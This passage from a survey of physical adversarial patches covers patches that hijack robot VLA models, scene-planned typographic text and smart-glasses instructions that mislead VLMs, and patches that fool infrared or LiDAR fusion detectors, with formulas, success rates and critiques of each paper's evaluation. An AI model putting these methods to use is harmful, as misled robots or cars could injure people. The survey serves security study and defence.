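Here g is the direction in which the loss on the robot's action grows fastest, and s is the step size. Mixing in the reference serves the same purpose as the penalty R(z), pulling the patch back towards the original picture. An attacker with the model's weights computes g directly. An attacker who sees only the predicted actions estimates g by trying 2,048 random variations of the code per update and averaging them, weighted by their losses. One patch takes 100 updates, or about 205,000 queries.

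The table shows how often the robot failed its task in the LIBERO simulator, averaged over the four suites. The ordinary picture is an unoptimised natural patch.

| Patch in view | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| Black-box pixel patch | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| DURA, black-box | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA, white-box | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary picture alone made OpenVLA fail 16 percentage points more often, and the black-box pixel patch raised the failure rate only slightly more. If every run that fails with the ordinary picture would also fail with DURA, then the black-box attack made about 77% of the remaining runs fail. The gap between DURA and the ordinary picture is smallest on tasks with several stages, where OpenVLA failed 80% of the time with DURA and 67% with the picture.

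The paper also measures the share of time steps in which OpenVLA performs the attacker's chosen action, because failure alone doesn't prove that the attacker controls the robot. That share was 25.0% without a patch, 67.3% with the black-box patch and 82.0% with the white-box patch.

The attack's success also depended on patch size. With full access on the Spatial tasks, it had a modest effect when the patch covered at most 1% of the image, but it succeeded 77% of the time at 2% and 99% at 5%.

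The paper also lists a rate of 79.3% for "physical" black-box patches, which were optimised on a model trained with real robot data but tested in the simulator. In the actual physical test, a Franka arm had to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when a printed patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. The demonstration is convincing, but without a count of trials it doesn't give a success rate.

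### What a natural look costs

Restricting the search to natural pictures can't improve the best possible attack, because an unrestricted search could find the same pictures. In 2023 tests by Lin and colleagues, the natural patch was weaker than a pixel patch. A pixel patch optimised on YOLOv2 lowered that detector's score to 2.7 and the average across nine detectors to 19.9. The natural patch optimised on YOLOv2 lowered them to 11.6 and 41.2. A generated picture with no optimisation lowered the average to 66.2, so part of the effect comes from just putting a picture on a person.

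Text-to-image patches involve a similar trade-off. In tests by Ji and colleagues, NDDA's ordinary stop-sign pictures succeeded 60.4% of the time across angles and detectors, while those in the wrong colour succeeded 44.9% of the time. In general, the more features the prompt changed, the less often the patch worked.

The restriction can help an attacker with limited access, though. When Ji and colleagues optimised pixels directly, the patches did well on the angles and detector used in training but poorly on others. The learned word carried over better. DURA also used its queries much more efficiently than the black-box pixel attack on OpenVLA, probably because random changes to the code still produce coherent pictures. The researchers had to adapt the pixel attack themselves because no rival existed, which weakens the comparison.

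A natural look may also help a patch evade software more than it helps it evade people. Lin and colleagues tested Segment and Complete, a defence that finds and removes patches. With the defence on, YOLOv2's score rose from 2.7 to 24.5 under the pixel patch but was only 11.6 under the natural one, so the natural patch was the stronger attack. Lin and colleagues suggest that the defence failed because its training patches were all noise.

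Kazoom and colleagues report that adding both similarity terms to the loss raised success rates on ImageNet rather than lowering them. The rates rose from about 75%, with a loss that rewards only the target class, to between 97.9% and 99.99%. Extra terms can make training more stable, but the size of the increase is surprising because adding either term alone changed almost nothing.

### Who judged the patches natural

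The evidence that these patches look natural is weaker than the evidence that they fool models.

| Method | Who or what judged naturalness | Shown in the scene? | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Two surveys of 30 people | No | Cardboard held by people |
| Lin and colleagues | 114 people | No | T-shirts |
| Ji and colleagues | None in the main evaluation | – | Paper beside a road |
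| Kazoom and colleagues | 10 people | Yes | None |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | Six automatic measures | Yes | One robot task |

Lin and colleagues showed participants examples of natural patches and then asked them to rate others. Their diffusion patches received 69.3% "natural" votes, compared with 14.0% for the GAN patches and 2.6% for the pixel patch. Real pictures received 99.99% and another method's patches 0.01%. A share of 0.01% would require at least 10,000 votes, or about 88 per participant, so those two figures probably aren't exact counts. The gap between the diffusion and GAN patches is still large, and participants preferred the diffusion patch in 80.8% of direct comparisons.

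But these raters saw each patch by itself, so they judged whether it looked real, not whether anyone would notice it on a wall or a shirt. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) defines a natural image for its raters as one with realistic scenes, genuine lighting and structure. A photograph of a cat meets that definition but would attract attention on a traffic light, while a dull grey smudge might fail it and go unnoticed. People would notice a picture of a dog on a T-shirt without finding it suspicious, which is probably all the wearer needs.

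Some studies come closer to testing whether people would notice a patch. Raters in *AdvART* (2023) scored the absence of conspicuous patterns as well as naturalness. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) showed 130 people whole adversarial images one at a time. The participants called images made with the paper's method "natural and realistic" 80.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for images with faint noise all over and 19.0% for those with the classic patch. There was no rate for untouched photographs to compare these with. Kazoom and colleagues call a patch realistic if at least eight of ten people say it blends into the scene, but they don't report how many patches passed.

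Asking people whether an image looks natural hints that something may be wrong with it, and a guard or driver gets no such hint. Researchers could instead give people an unrelated task in the scene, ask afterwards what they noticed, and repeat the test with a harmless poster of the same size. In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took a step in this direction for driving scenes by recording where people looked as well as how they rated each attack. They argue that judging naturalness case by case leads to errors, bias and inconsistent results, and trained a network to predict human ratings.

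Automatic measures are easy to repeat, but their scores may not reflect how natural a patch looks. DURA's evaluation used six measures and 80 crops showing the patch and its surroundings. Two of the measures compare each crop with the same scene without the patch, so they penalise any added object, even an ordinary one. Another measures how much neighbouring pixels differ within the patch, so a blank sheet of paper would get a perfect score.

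## Planning what a patch says and where it goes

A typographic patch has to mislead the model and also look as if it belongs in the scene. The attacker must decide what to write, which surface should carry it and how to draw the letters, and these decisions constrain each other. The most damaging position for a word may be on somebody's face, where nobody would write, and a word that suits a shop wall may have nothing to do with the user's question. As a planning problem, the attacker looks for the text t, region R and style s that

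maximise Pr( wrong answer | image with t drawn in R in style s )

where R has to be a surface that could plausibly carry writing. An attacker can't compute a gradient for plausibility, so researchers have handed this planning to language models that can look at pictures.

### SceneTAP's plan for a freezer

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o as the planner, giving it a photograph, a question about the photograph and the correct answer. In the paper's worked example, the photograph shows a freezer with an ice-cream advertisement on its door, and "vegetables" is one of the wrong answer choices.

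The planner first identifies the details that matter for the question, including the freezer, the advertisement and the word "hielo" (Spanish for ice). It then chooses a wrong answer that is believable in the scene and shortens it to at most three simple words, here "veggies". If a question offers only two options, the planner has to use the incorrect one.

To let the planner refer precisely to parts of the photograph, a segmentation model divides it into numbered objects and surfaces. The planner describes a good spot in words, such as "on the wall above the freezer", and gives the number of the matching region. It then reviews the plan and moves the word if it would hide the feature the question is about, is too far from the relevant object, or is on grass, water or skin. Finally, the planner writes a caption for the finished picture, and TextDiffuser, a diffusion model built to draw legible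 words, paints "veggies" on the wall. For a physical attack, someone prints the lettering and sticks it up in the planned place.

The method requires no training, and the planner gets no feedback from the target model. It works less well in scenes with no surface to write on, such as open countryside.

### Which words and positions mislead

Cao and colleagues first tested which kinds of words do the most harm. They took 100 image-question pairs that LLaVA-1.5 had answered correctly and put one word in the centre of each picture. For the question "What is on this left wrist?", the four kinds of words were:

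| | Fits the scene | Doesn't fit the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Could answer the question | "Bracelet" | "Tattoo" |
| Couldn't answer the question | "Bench" | "Jessica" |

Words that fit both the question and the scene, like "bracelet", succeeded most often. Words that fit neither succeeded least often.

A larger experiment supports the finding about the question but complicates the one about the scene. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) replaced the attack text in 1,810 image-question pairs with words of the same four kinds. Words that couldn't answer the question did little harm, whether or not they matched the picture. Among words that could answer it, those that matched the picture did less harm than those that didn't, with accuracy 10.3 percentage points higher on Qwen2.5-VL and 11.7 points higher on LLaVA-OneVision.

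SceneTAP's result appears to be the opposite because the two papers mean different things by a match. In SceneTAP, "bracelet" is a wrong answer that would be normal in the scene. Lu and colleagues chose words supported by the part of the picture that the question is about, and such words may point towards the right answer. The most useful word for an attacker is probably one that is wrong about the queried object but normal for its surroundings.

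To study position, Cao and colleagues moved a word across a picture in steps of 10 pixels and measured how far the model's score for the wrong answer exceeded its score for the right one. The word "gray" was most effective near a white towel when the question asked for the towel's colour, and "plate" was most effective around a snake's body when the model had to identify the snake. They mapped only these two pictures. Some of the effect in the snake picture may come from the word covering part of the snake, which they could have measured by moving a meaningless string over the same grid.

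Position seems to matter most for small patches, at least with object detectors. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024) pasted altered stop signs into street photographs at nine positions and four sizes. The signs came from NDDA, a text-to-image method by Sato and colleagues. The detector's confidence was fairly steady across positions for the two larger sizes but varied substantially for the two smaller ones. The street also mattered. YOLOv5 identified one patch as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one street but missed it at the same position and size in another.

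Lu and colleagues also compared the effects of the text's wording and appearance, using 600 attacked pairs, a third of them from SceneTAP. Two models averaged 57.1% accuracy on the attacked pictures and 88.9% on clean ones. Changing how the text looked, for example by blurring it or using another font, raised accuracy to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards wording, because the changes in appearance were mild (the rotation was only 6 degrees) and the changes in meaning included deleting the text. The results show that a word stays harmful as long as the model can read it easily, but they provide little evidence about writing that is too small or far away to read easily.

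### How much the planning adds

The table shows how often GPT-4o answered wrongly in the tests by Cao and colleagues. The first four rows cover two-choice questions. LingoQA contains open questions about driving scenes, and VQAv2 contains open questions about everyday photographs.

| Questions | No attack | Word in the centre | SceneTAP | Net rise from SceneTAP (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 0.2% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 7.6 |
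| Visual attributes | 3.1% | 10.8% | 14.9% | 11.8 |
| Counting | 2.4% | 6.8% | 15.3% | 12.9 |
| Common sense | 6.6% | 26.0% | 39.0% | 32.4 |
| LingoQA | 47.1% | 50.9% | 73.4% | 26.3 |
| VQAv2 | 35.6% | 39.8% | 52.4% | 16.8 |

The paper calls all these figures attack success rates, although GPT-4o answered 47.1% of LingoQA questions wrong with nothing added to the pictures. The paper formally defines an attack as successful only when the model answers with the planted word. The figures for open questions presumably count any wrong answer instead.

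The net rise is a better measure, but it also depends on how many answers were right before the attack. If SceneTAP turned no wrong answers right, it turned about half of GPT-4o's right answers wrong on LingoQA, a quarter on VQAv2, a third on the common-sense questions and fewer than one in twelve on object recognition. A written word probably has more influence when the model has to infer the answer than when the object is clearly visible.

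Planning doesn't always help. On object recognition with LLaVA, a word placed in the centre produced a 43.8% error rate, compared with 39.4% for SceneTAP. The results for another model, MiniGPT-v2, need checking because the figures for visual attributes and counting are identical in all four conditions.

In an ablation on LLaVA, Cao and colleagues added the parts of the plan one at a time. Planning the wording raised the success rate on VQAv2 but made no difference on two-choice questions, where the wrong answer is fixed. Moving the word from the centre to the planned region raised the rate further. Adding the review step lowered it slightly but put the word on a more plausible surface, and drawing the word with the diffusion model raised the rate again. The main results probably correspond to the start and end of this sequence, with the rate rising from 32.6% to 55.4% on VQAv2 and from 19.5%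 to 28.2% on questions about visual attributes.

The gain from the last step is surprising, since a word that blends in should be less noticeable. TextDiffuser repaints part of the picture, so it may also remove details that the model needs. Repainting the same region without a word would be a useful control.

Lu and colleagues re-tested 1,572 SceneTAP image-question pairs on newer models, though none from 2026. The error rate was 28.1% on Qwen2.5-VL, 27.7% on LLaVA-OneVision, 40.7% on InternVL3.5 and 13.2% on GPT-4.1-mini. Their results table doesn't include error rates for the clean images, so the increase caused by the attack is unknown. Their defence, which replaces suspicious text with irrelevant words, reduced error rates to between 7.3% and 12.7%. The planted words therefore seem to cause most of the errors on the three open models, but only about 6 percentage points of the error rate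 on GPT-4.1-mini.

### What the SceneTAP planner knows

SceneTAP's planner receives both the correct answer and the exact question. An attacker at the scene could often work out the answer, but the question is much harder to get. A driving system may use the same question for every frame, but a person wearing smart glasses can ask anything. Ling and colleagues classify SceneTAP as physically feasible but dependent on the user's question. Its success rates are therefore optimistic for an attacker who has to guess the question.

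Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, make a weaker assumption. Their attacker knows only the type of scene, and prepares text that works on average over the questions people are likely to ask there:

maximise E [ success( answer to q, given the image with the text ) ]

Here E is an average over likely questions q. For instance, a visually impaired user near a staircase may ask in various ways whether the path ahead is safe. The attacker compares candidate texts digitally before putting one up. The texts are instructions to the model rather than false labels.

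Li and colleagues tested 12 models with photographs taken through smart glasses in more than 200 places. Success rates reached 96% in simulation and 60% in the real world. These are maximums and don't show how well a typical attack works. The researchers also tried text that the wearer would not read, either in a foreign language or in fluorescent writing that people find hard to notice, so that the wording could be less plausible.

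SceneTAP's claim that its text looks natural is also weakly supported. A ChatGPT-4o model scored each picture out of ten, with one point for each criterion, such as lighting, perspective and choice of surface. SceneTAP averaged between 4.7 and 6.1 points, compared with 0.8 to 3.3 for words placed in the centre. No people rated the pictures, and the planner and scorer are versions of the same model, so the scorer may miss the planner's mistakes. Most of the criteria test for signs that the text was edited into the photograph. A printed sheet on a real wall automatically has the right shadows, but its wording, such as "veggies", may still look out of place to passers-by.

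The paper averages the naturalness score with the error rate to get a combined score out of 100. On LingoQA with GPT-4o, SceneTAP scores 63.8, but about 24 of those points come from mistakes GPT-4o makes without any attack.

The physical evidence consists of four cases in which Cao and colleagues printed the planned words, put them up, photographed the scenes again and showed four models' answers. These cases show that a printed plan can work, but they don't give a success rate. When Burbano and colleagues tested SceneTAP digitally, its results varied widely between tasks.

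### Choosing a surface for an optimised pattern

A planner can also choose the surface for a patch that contains no words. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) try to make a VLM describe a stop sign in a street that has none. They give GPT-4o a driving photograph with numbered regions, and it picks a large, flat, unobstructed surface that would suit a painted advertisement, such as the side of a parked vehicle.

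The attack then works out the patch's shape. It gives every pixel a value that is 1 at the centre of the chosen region and falls with the distance d from it:

Φ = exp( -d² / (2σ²) )

The constant σ sets how quickly the value falls. The patch covers every pixel whose value is at least the threshold τ, so it starts round. At each step, the attack raises Φ at pixels where the gradient shows that coverage would help, and raises τ by 0.002. Suppose two pixels both start at 0.62, when τ is 0.60, and the attack raises one of them to 0.66. After 20 steps, τ is 0.64, so the raised pixel is still in the patch and the other has dropped out. The patch shrinks until it covers about 1% of the picture.

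At the same time, the attack changes the patch's pixels by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. It uses three CLIP encoders to move the photograph's features towards those of a stop-sign picture, and relies on the effect transferring to other models. The pattern starts from the surface's appearance, so the attacker has to photograph the spot first.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack on 992 driving photographs and 12 VLMs, using GPT-4o to judge success. The success rate was 40.3% on GPT-4o, 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4, compared with zero without a patch. FOA-Attack, the best competing attack, reached 34.3%, 24.1% and 13.4% on the same three models.

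These comparisons don't show whether GPT-4o's choice of surface makes the attack stronger, because the rival patches went in the same regions. The ablation tested the patch's shape but didn't include a random region. Replacing the adaptive shape with a fixed square lowered success by 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points on four models. On GPT-4o, the difference was 2.4 points, or about 24 photographs.

For the physical test, Guo and colleagues printed patches for ten scenes and tried each on four models. The printed patches succeeded in 8 of 40 trials, and the digital versions succeeded in 15 of 40. By comparison, FOA-Attack succeeded in 2 printed and 8 digital trials.

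### Agents that test their own patches

MAGIC attacks object detectors instead of VLMs and divides the planning among three agents based on GPT-4o. The first writes a prompt for an image generator, aiming for a patch that a detector classifies as a stop sign but people see as abstract art. The second chooses where to put the patch and how large to make it. The third runs the target detector on the result and has a language model score how natural the position and size look. If either score is too low, it suggests changes and the process starts again.

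In six street photographs, MAGIC's patches fooled three detectors 84% of the time on average. The best type of NDDA patch for each street averaged 45% at random positions and 49% at positions chosen by the second agent. Xing and colleagues also removed parts of the system in two of the streets:

| Version | First street | Second street |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-writing agent only | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| With the placement agent | 5.3% | 5.0% |
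| With detector feedback, no placement agent | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Full system | 80.7% | 84.0% |

Placement helps little if the patch doesn't fool the detector. Detector feedback makes a much larger difference, but it requires access to the target detector's output. It also makes the comparison with NDDA uneven, because MAGIC can replace a patch that fails, while the NDDA patches are not revised. *SceneTAP* has no equivalent test against its target. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) investigates whether an attack's effectiveness can be estimated from how closely the text and image vectors align, which could substitute for such a test.

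The naturalness scores have a similar problem. MAGIC's patches averaged 0.89 to 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.20 to 0.40 for NDDA patches at random positions. But MAGIC revises any patch that scores too low, so its high scores are partly a result of this selection.

Xing and colleagues printed patches for a bus stop and a road beside a college. The patches could still fool detectors, but generally with lower confidence than in the digital tests, and the main results don't include a physical success rate. Ji and colleagues later tested MAGIC from many viewing angles, and on average it succeeded only about a quarter of the time.

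## Patches that fool cameras together with infrared or LiDAR sensors

Designers of cars and security systems often add a second kind of sensor so that a weakness in one doesn't disable the whole system. A thermal infrared camera records heat and works in the dark. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and builds a 3D point cloud. If a system reports a person whenever either detector finds one, a patch that fools only the ordinary camera won't hide the person, so the attacker has to make both detectors fail at the same time.

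How much protection a second sensor adds depends on how the system combines the two. If the system reports a person only when both detectors agree, an attacker can hide someone by fooling either one, so the second sensor helps the attacker. Other systems mix the data from both sensors in a single network before making a decision. Attacks on visible and infrared cameras have mostly tried to disturb both cameras with one object, while attacks on camera-LiDAR systems can exploit the mixing.

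### What one object can control

Printed colours change the visible light that a surface reflects, but a thermal camera records the heat radiation coming from the surface, which depends mainly on its temperature and emissivity (how efficiently the material radiates). A printed sheet has nearly the same temperature all over, and its inks usually differ little in emissivity, so the pattern disappears in the thermal image and leaves a plain shape. Conversely, a cold pack under a jacket can be obvious in infrared but hidden from an ordinary camera.

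The shape of a cut-out patch affects both the visible and infrared images because the patch covers the same part of a person in each. Material can also affect both. Aerogel, an insulating material, looks white to an ordinary camera and dark in infrared because it blocks body heat. Temperature affects only the infrared image, where cold packs appear dark and small light bulbs appear bright.

A patch's colour and heat are hard to control independently in the same place. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (Hu and Shi, 2023) describes an earlier patch that combined a printed poster with sandpaper, steel and aluminium, which differ in emissivity. Hu and Shi object that the poster covered the metal and made the infrared pattern fainter.

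### One shape for two detectors

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, avoided this conflict by optimising only the shape. They attacked pairs of pedestrian detectors, one for visible images and one for infrared, with pieces of aerogel worn on the body. The usual masking formula applies to both images with the same mask m, but the patch is filled with white in one and a dark shade in the other. The attack succeeds when

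max( c_vis, c_inf ) < threshold

where c_vis and c_inf are the two detectors' confidence scores for the person.

The search starts with anchor points placed around a circle. Each point can move only within its own sector, so the outline can't cross itself. Each point must also stay outside a small inner circle, which prevents very narrow shapes, and inside a border around the body. A smooth curve joins the points, which makes the shape easy to cut out with scissors.

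The attacker sees the detectors' scores but not their gradients, so the search uses differential evolution. It keeps a population of 30 shapes and combines and alters them to create new ones. Each new shape is compared with an existing one and replaces it if it scores better. The search runs for up to 200 rounds, or about 6,000 shapes. It is repeated for every pair of images, so it does not produce a universal patch.

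The two detectors may not weaken at the same rate, so Wei and colleagues measure the attack's progress on each:

progress = (clean score - attacked score) / (clean score - threshold)

Progress reaches 1 when the score falls to the threshold. The search ranks shapes by

fitness = exp( λ * min( progress_vis, progress_inf ) )

In an invented example, both clean scores are 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5. One shape lowers the visible score to 0.1 but the infrared score only to 0.8, giving progress values of 2.0 and 0.25. Another lowers both scores to 0.48, giving 1.05 for each. Adding the two values would favour the first shape (2.25 against 2.10), although the infrared detector still detects the person. Taking the minimum favours the second shape, which fools both detectors.

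The attack on YOLOv3 succeeded 73.33% of the time when the search used the minimum of the two progress values, compared with 50.83% when it added them. The exponential is harder to justify, because the printed algorithm uses fitness only to rank shapes, and changing λ between positive values doesn't alter the ranking. Yet the success rate reportedly dropped sharply when λ went from 2 to 3, so either the code uses fitness in some other way or the results vary a good deal between runs.

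### How often both detectors failed

Wei and colleagues tested the attack on 120 pairs of visible and infrared photographs in which the detectors had recognised the person with high confidence. They counted the attack as successful only if both detectors missed the person in the same pair. This happened in 88 pairs (73.33%) with YOLOv3 and 83 (69.17%) with Faster R-CNN.

The infrared detector was harder to fool: on YOLOv3, the patches reduced average precision by 99.19% in visible images and 74.31% in infrared. Plain shapes such as circles and squares, with the same size and position as the optimised patches, succeeded only 5.23% of the time on average. This shows that shape matters, but the comparison favours the optimised patches, which came from thousands of trials on the same image. A stricter control would have used the same number of queries to search for the best position of a plain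 circle.

Small errors in attaching the patch also lowered the attack's success rate, which in a simulation fell to 64.17% with a 3-pixel shift and 55.00% with a 5-pixel shift.

In the physical test, a person wore the aerogel shapes and moved slightly while cameras recorded about 200 frames per setting. The attack succeeded in 73.5% of frames from the front at 4 metres, 71.0% at 6 metres, 57.0% outdoors and 46.5% at an angle of 30 degrees. Wei and colleagues don't restate whether both detectors had to fail in the same frame, although the videos came from both kinds of sensor. The frames come from short recordings at 10 per second, so they are not independent trials. Wei and colleagues did not compare the shapes with an ordinary piece of aerogel.

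*Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), a longer version by the same researchers, addresses the patch's weakness when viewed at an angle. The method locates 33 points on the body to simulate how each patch shape would look from the left and right, then scores the shape by its worst result across three views and both sensors. It can also optimise the patch's position. The abstract reports a success rate of over 80% against several detectors.

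### A poster with a cold pack behind it

Hu and Shi argued that plain white aerogel is too weak in visible light. Their patch, designed mainly for vehicles, has a colour pattern on the front and cold packs on the back. They optimise it in two stages:

1. The search finds an irregular octagon that fools the infrared detector. Each corner must stay in its own outer cell of a three-by-three grid, which stops the shape from shrinking to the middle or leaving the vehicle.
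2. The octagon stays fixed while a second search fills it with coloured squares, like a QR code in colour, to fool the visible detector.

Both stages use particle swarm optimisation, which tries many candidates at once and moves each towards its own best version so far and the best found by the whole group. Like the aerogel method, it needs only confidence scores.

In digital tests with YOLOv3, the attack succeeded on 98.17% of image pairs after an average of 43 queries, compared with 89.73% after 198 queries for Wei and colleagues' patch. The printed formula for the success rate gives the share of attacks that did not fool both detectors, but this must be a misprint. The defence test counts the attack as defeated if either detector recognises the target, so the 98.17% is presumably the share of image pairs in which both detectors missed it.

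The colour pattern may matter less than it seems, since the attack still succeeded 90.00% of the time with a single colour instead of an 18-by-18 colour grid. The patch's size could explain part of this success. If the three-by-three grid spans the vehicle's whole bounding box, as the description suggests, an octagon with its corners in the middle of their cells covers 44% of the box. Testing an ordinary poster of that size would show how much of the attack's success comes from just hiding the vehicle.

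DETR was the most resistant of the six detectors, with the attack achieving a joint success rate of 50.00% against it. Hu and Shi suggest that transformers may be more resilient. Lovisotto and colleagues' corner patch casts doubt on this because it nearly disabled one version of DETR. However, they had access to the model's weights, while the octagon was found through a short search that used only scores.

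The physical results give one rate per sensor. Across five viewing angles, the infrared detector failed 100% of the time and the visible detector 87.5%. In general, two separate rates a and b only limit the joint rate:

a + b - 1 ≤ joint rate ≤ min( a, b )

If a patch fools each of two cameras in 70% of trials, it could fool both at once in anywhere from 40% to 70% of them. Here the infrared rate is 100%, so the joint rate would equal the visible-light rate of 87.5% if both cameras recorded the same trials. Hu and Shi don't say whether they did, or how many photographs they took. The visible-light rate was 50% at 30 degrees to one side and 81.8% at 30 degrees to the other. The second figure fits 9 successes in 11 photographs, so the samples may be small.

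### CFGPatch and visible-infrared VLMs

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Visible-Infrared VLMs* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) applied the idea of a shared shape to models that connect images with text. Its attack, CFGPatch, targets pairs of models, one for visible images and a copy adapted to infrared. Each model labels its own image separately, and an attack succeeds when both choose a wrong label.

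The shape is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. It starts with a triangle and adds smaller triangles at two further levels. Curves replace the straight edges, and the search can adjust how strongly they bend. The visible and infrared images share the same outline, and both are filled with a texture based on the Fraser spiral, an optical illusion in which separate circles seem to form a spiral. The texture is in colour in the visible image and in shades of grey in the infrared one.

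For each model, the loss ℓ falls as the best wrong label pulls ahead of the right one, and r measures the size of that lead. CFGPatch combines them as

L = max( ℓ_vis, ℓ_inf ) + 0.55 * min( ℓ_vis, ℓ_inf ) + λ * | r_vis - r_inf |

The loss's first term focuses on the model that is harder to fool, the second gives some weight to the easier one, and the third penalises a large gap between them. Particle swarm optimisation searches with 20 candidates for up to 150 rounds. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the loss over changes in position, scale, blur and brightness, using two random samples per evaluation.

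The test started with 300 MS COCO photographs from 30 categories and used only the pairs that both models classified correctly without a patch. The table shows how often the attack changed the label. Random search chooses from the same family of patches by a simpler method.

| Encoder | Visible | Infrared | Both | Both, random search | Both, Hu and Shi's patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 69.54% | 84.48% | 67.82% | 54.49% | 25.64% |
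| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.38% | 92.41% | 77.22% | 65.19% | 36.10% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.58% | 80.65% | 68.28% | 59.14% | 25.27% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 77.34% | 79.80% | 73.89% | 64.53% | 27.09% |

In the first row, the CFGPatch percentages fit 174 image pairs and the others fit 156, so the test sets were probably different. This can't explain CFGPatch's lead over Hu and Shi's patch, because even if it had succeeded on all 18 extra pairs, its rate on the other 156 would be 64.1%. Random search accounted for most of CFGPatch's success in every row, which suggests that being able to vary the shape and both textures matters more than the particle swarm. The earlier patches were designed for object detectors, so the comparison also doesn't show how well a similar patch designed for VLMs would do.

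The two models tended to fail on the same pairs. If their failures on OpenAI CLIP had been independent, the joint rate would have been 0.6954 * 0.8448 = 58.7%, rather than 67.82%. Some overlap is expected because the search targets joint failures. But the infrared images were also generated from the visible photographs by a neural network, so they contain no measurements of heat. A real thermal camera supplies information that the visible photograph lacks, which could make joint failure rarer.

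Chen and colleagues then had six VLMs caption the same altered images and answer questions about them, without optimising the patches again. Caption scores, as judged by GPT-5, fell by 7.8 to 15.2 points on visible images and by 13.1 to 20.1 points on infrared ones. On LLaVA-1.5, they fell from 78.5 to 65.4 on visible images and from 65.4 to 50.3 on infrared ones. Scores for answers to questions about visible images fell by 11.5 to 16.0 points. The effect therefore carries over to other tasks, but it's much weaker than the classification results suggest. The test had no harmless patch for comparison.

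Chen and colleagues did not build or photograph the patch, and building it would be difficult. The infrared texture needs fine differences in apparent temperature behind or within a separate colour pattern, the same conflict that weakened the poster over metal. The formula also lets the original image show through the patch, with an opacity that the search can adjust separately for each sensor, whereas an ordinary printed sheet is opaque.

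Patches designed only for infrared VLMs have fewer constraints because they don't also have to work in visible light. *InfraQR* (2026) uses a simple grid placed near the edge of the image. The patch in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* consists of a few curved lines, partly because coarse shapes are easier to attach and to capture reliably. Its optimisation simulates folds in cloth.

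### A camera patch against camera-LiDAR fusion

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked camera-LiDAR systems through the cameras and left the LiDAR data unchanged. LiDAR would seem to protect a car from a printed patch, because a flat sheet barely changes the distances the lasers measure. Other attackers have disturbed the LiDAR itself with lasers or specially shaped objects, which takes more equipment than a printer.

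The cameras are the less important input in the models they studied. One of these, BEVFusion-PKU, has a mean average precision (mAP, here on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.227 with cameras only, 0.649 with LiDAR only and 0.679 with both. It is an example of feature-level fusion, in which separate networks turn the images and the point cloud into features, and later layers combine them before detecting objects. In a simplified version, a combined feature is a weighted sum:

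c = w * a + v * b

Suppose a model combines a camera feature a and a LiDAR feature b into a weighted sum c, where w is the camera's weight. If a patch changes a by Δ, then c changes by w * Δ, even though b stays the same. For example, suppose the weights are 0.3 for the camera and 0.7 for the LiDAR, both features equal 1 when a pedestrian is present, and the model detects the pedestrian only if c is at least 0.5. Without a patch, c is 1. A patch that pushes the camera feature to -1 lowers c to 0.4. The model then misses the pedestrian, even though the LiDAR data is correct and has the larger weight, because the model makes no separate decision from the LiDAR alone.

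Decision-level fusion keeps the two detectors separate and compares their results afterwards. A camera patch then affects only the camera's result, and the outcome depends on how much weight the system gives that result. A disagreement between the detectors can trigger a warning, but the system can't tell from the disagreement which sensor is right. Cheng and colleagues note that two publicly available driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware, used this kind of fusion at the time, so their attack doesn't directly apply to those systems.

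### Where a fusion model is sensitive

The first stage of the attack finds the parts of the image where changes do the most harm. It optimises noise over the whole image together with a mask M that sets how strongly the noise applies at each point:

minimise L_adv + λ * L_mask

L_adv is the mean squared confidence of the detected objects, so it falls as the model stops detecting them. L_mask is the mean square of the mask M and penalises every change to the image. The mask therefore stays strong only where the noise lowers the detection scores enough to outweigh the penalty. After 2,000 steps, the mask shows where the model is sensitive to the noise.

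Cheng and colleagues call a model object-sensitive if the mask is, on average, more than three times as strong on objects as on the background. They call other models globally sensitive, meaning that changes to the road or a wall can also disrupt detection.

The second stage makes a printable patch. An attacker can place it on a single object to hide it from either type of model, or on the road to try to hide everything nearby from a globally sensitive model. The optimisation projects the flat patch into the 3D scene to get the perspective right, then averages over many frames and colour changes. The attacker needs the model's weights, as well as recordings of the target scene or object.

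The road patch measured 2 by 2.5 metres and lay 7 metres in front of a stationary car. The object patch measured 1 by 1 metre and covered about a ninth of the back of a vehicle. Each attack used half the frames from one driving scene for optimisation and the other half for testing.

| Model | Sensitivity | mAP, no patch | mAP, road patch | Target's score, no patch | Target's score, object patch |
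|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | Global | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Global | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | Object | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | Object | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | Object | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | Object | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | Object | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

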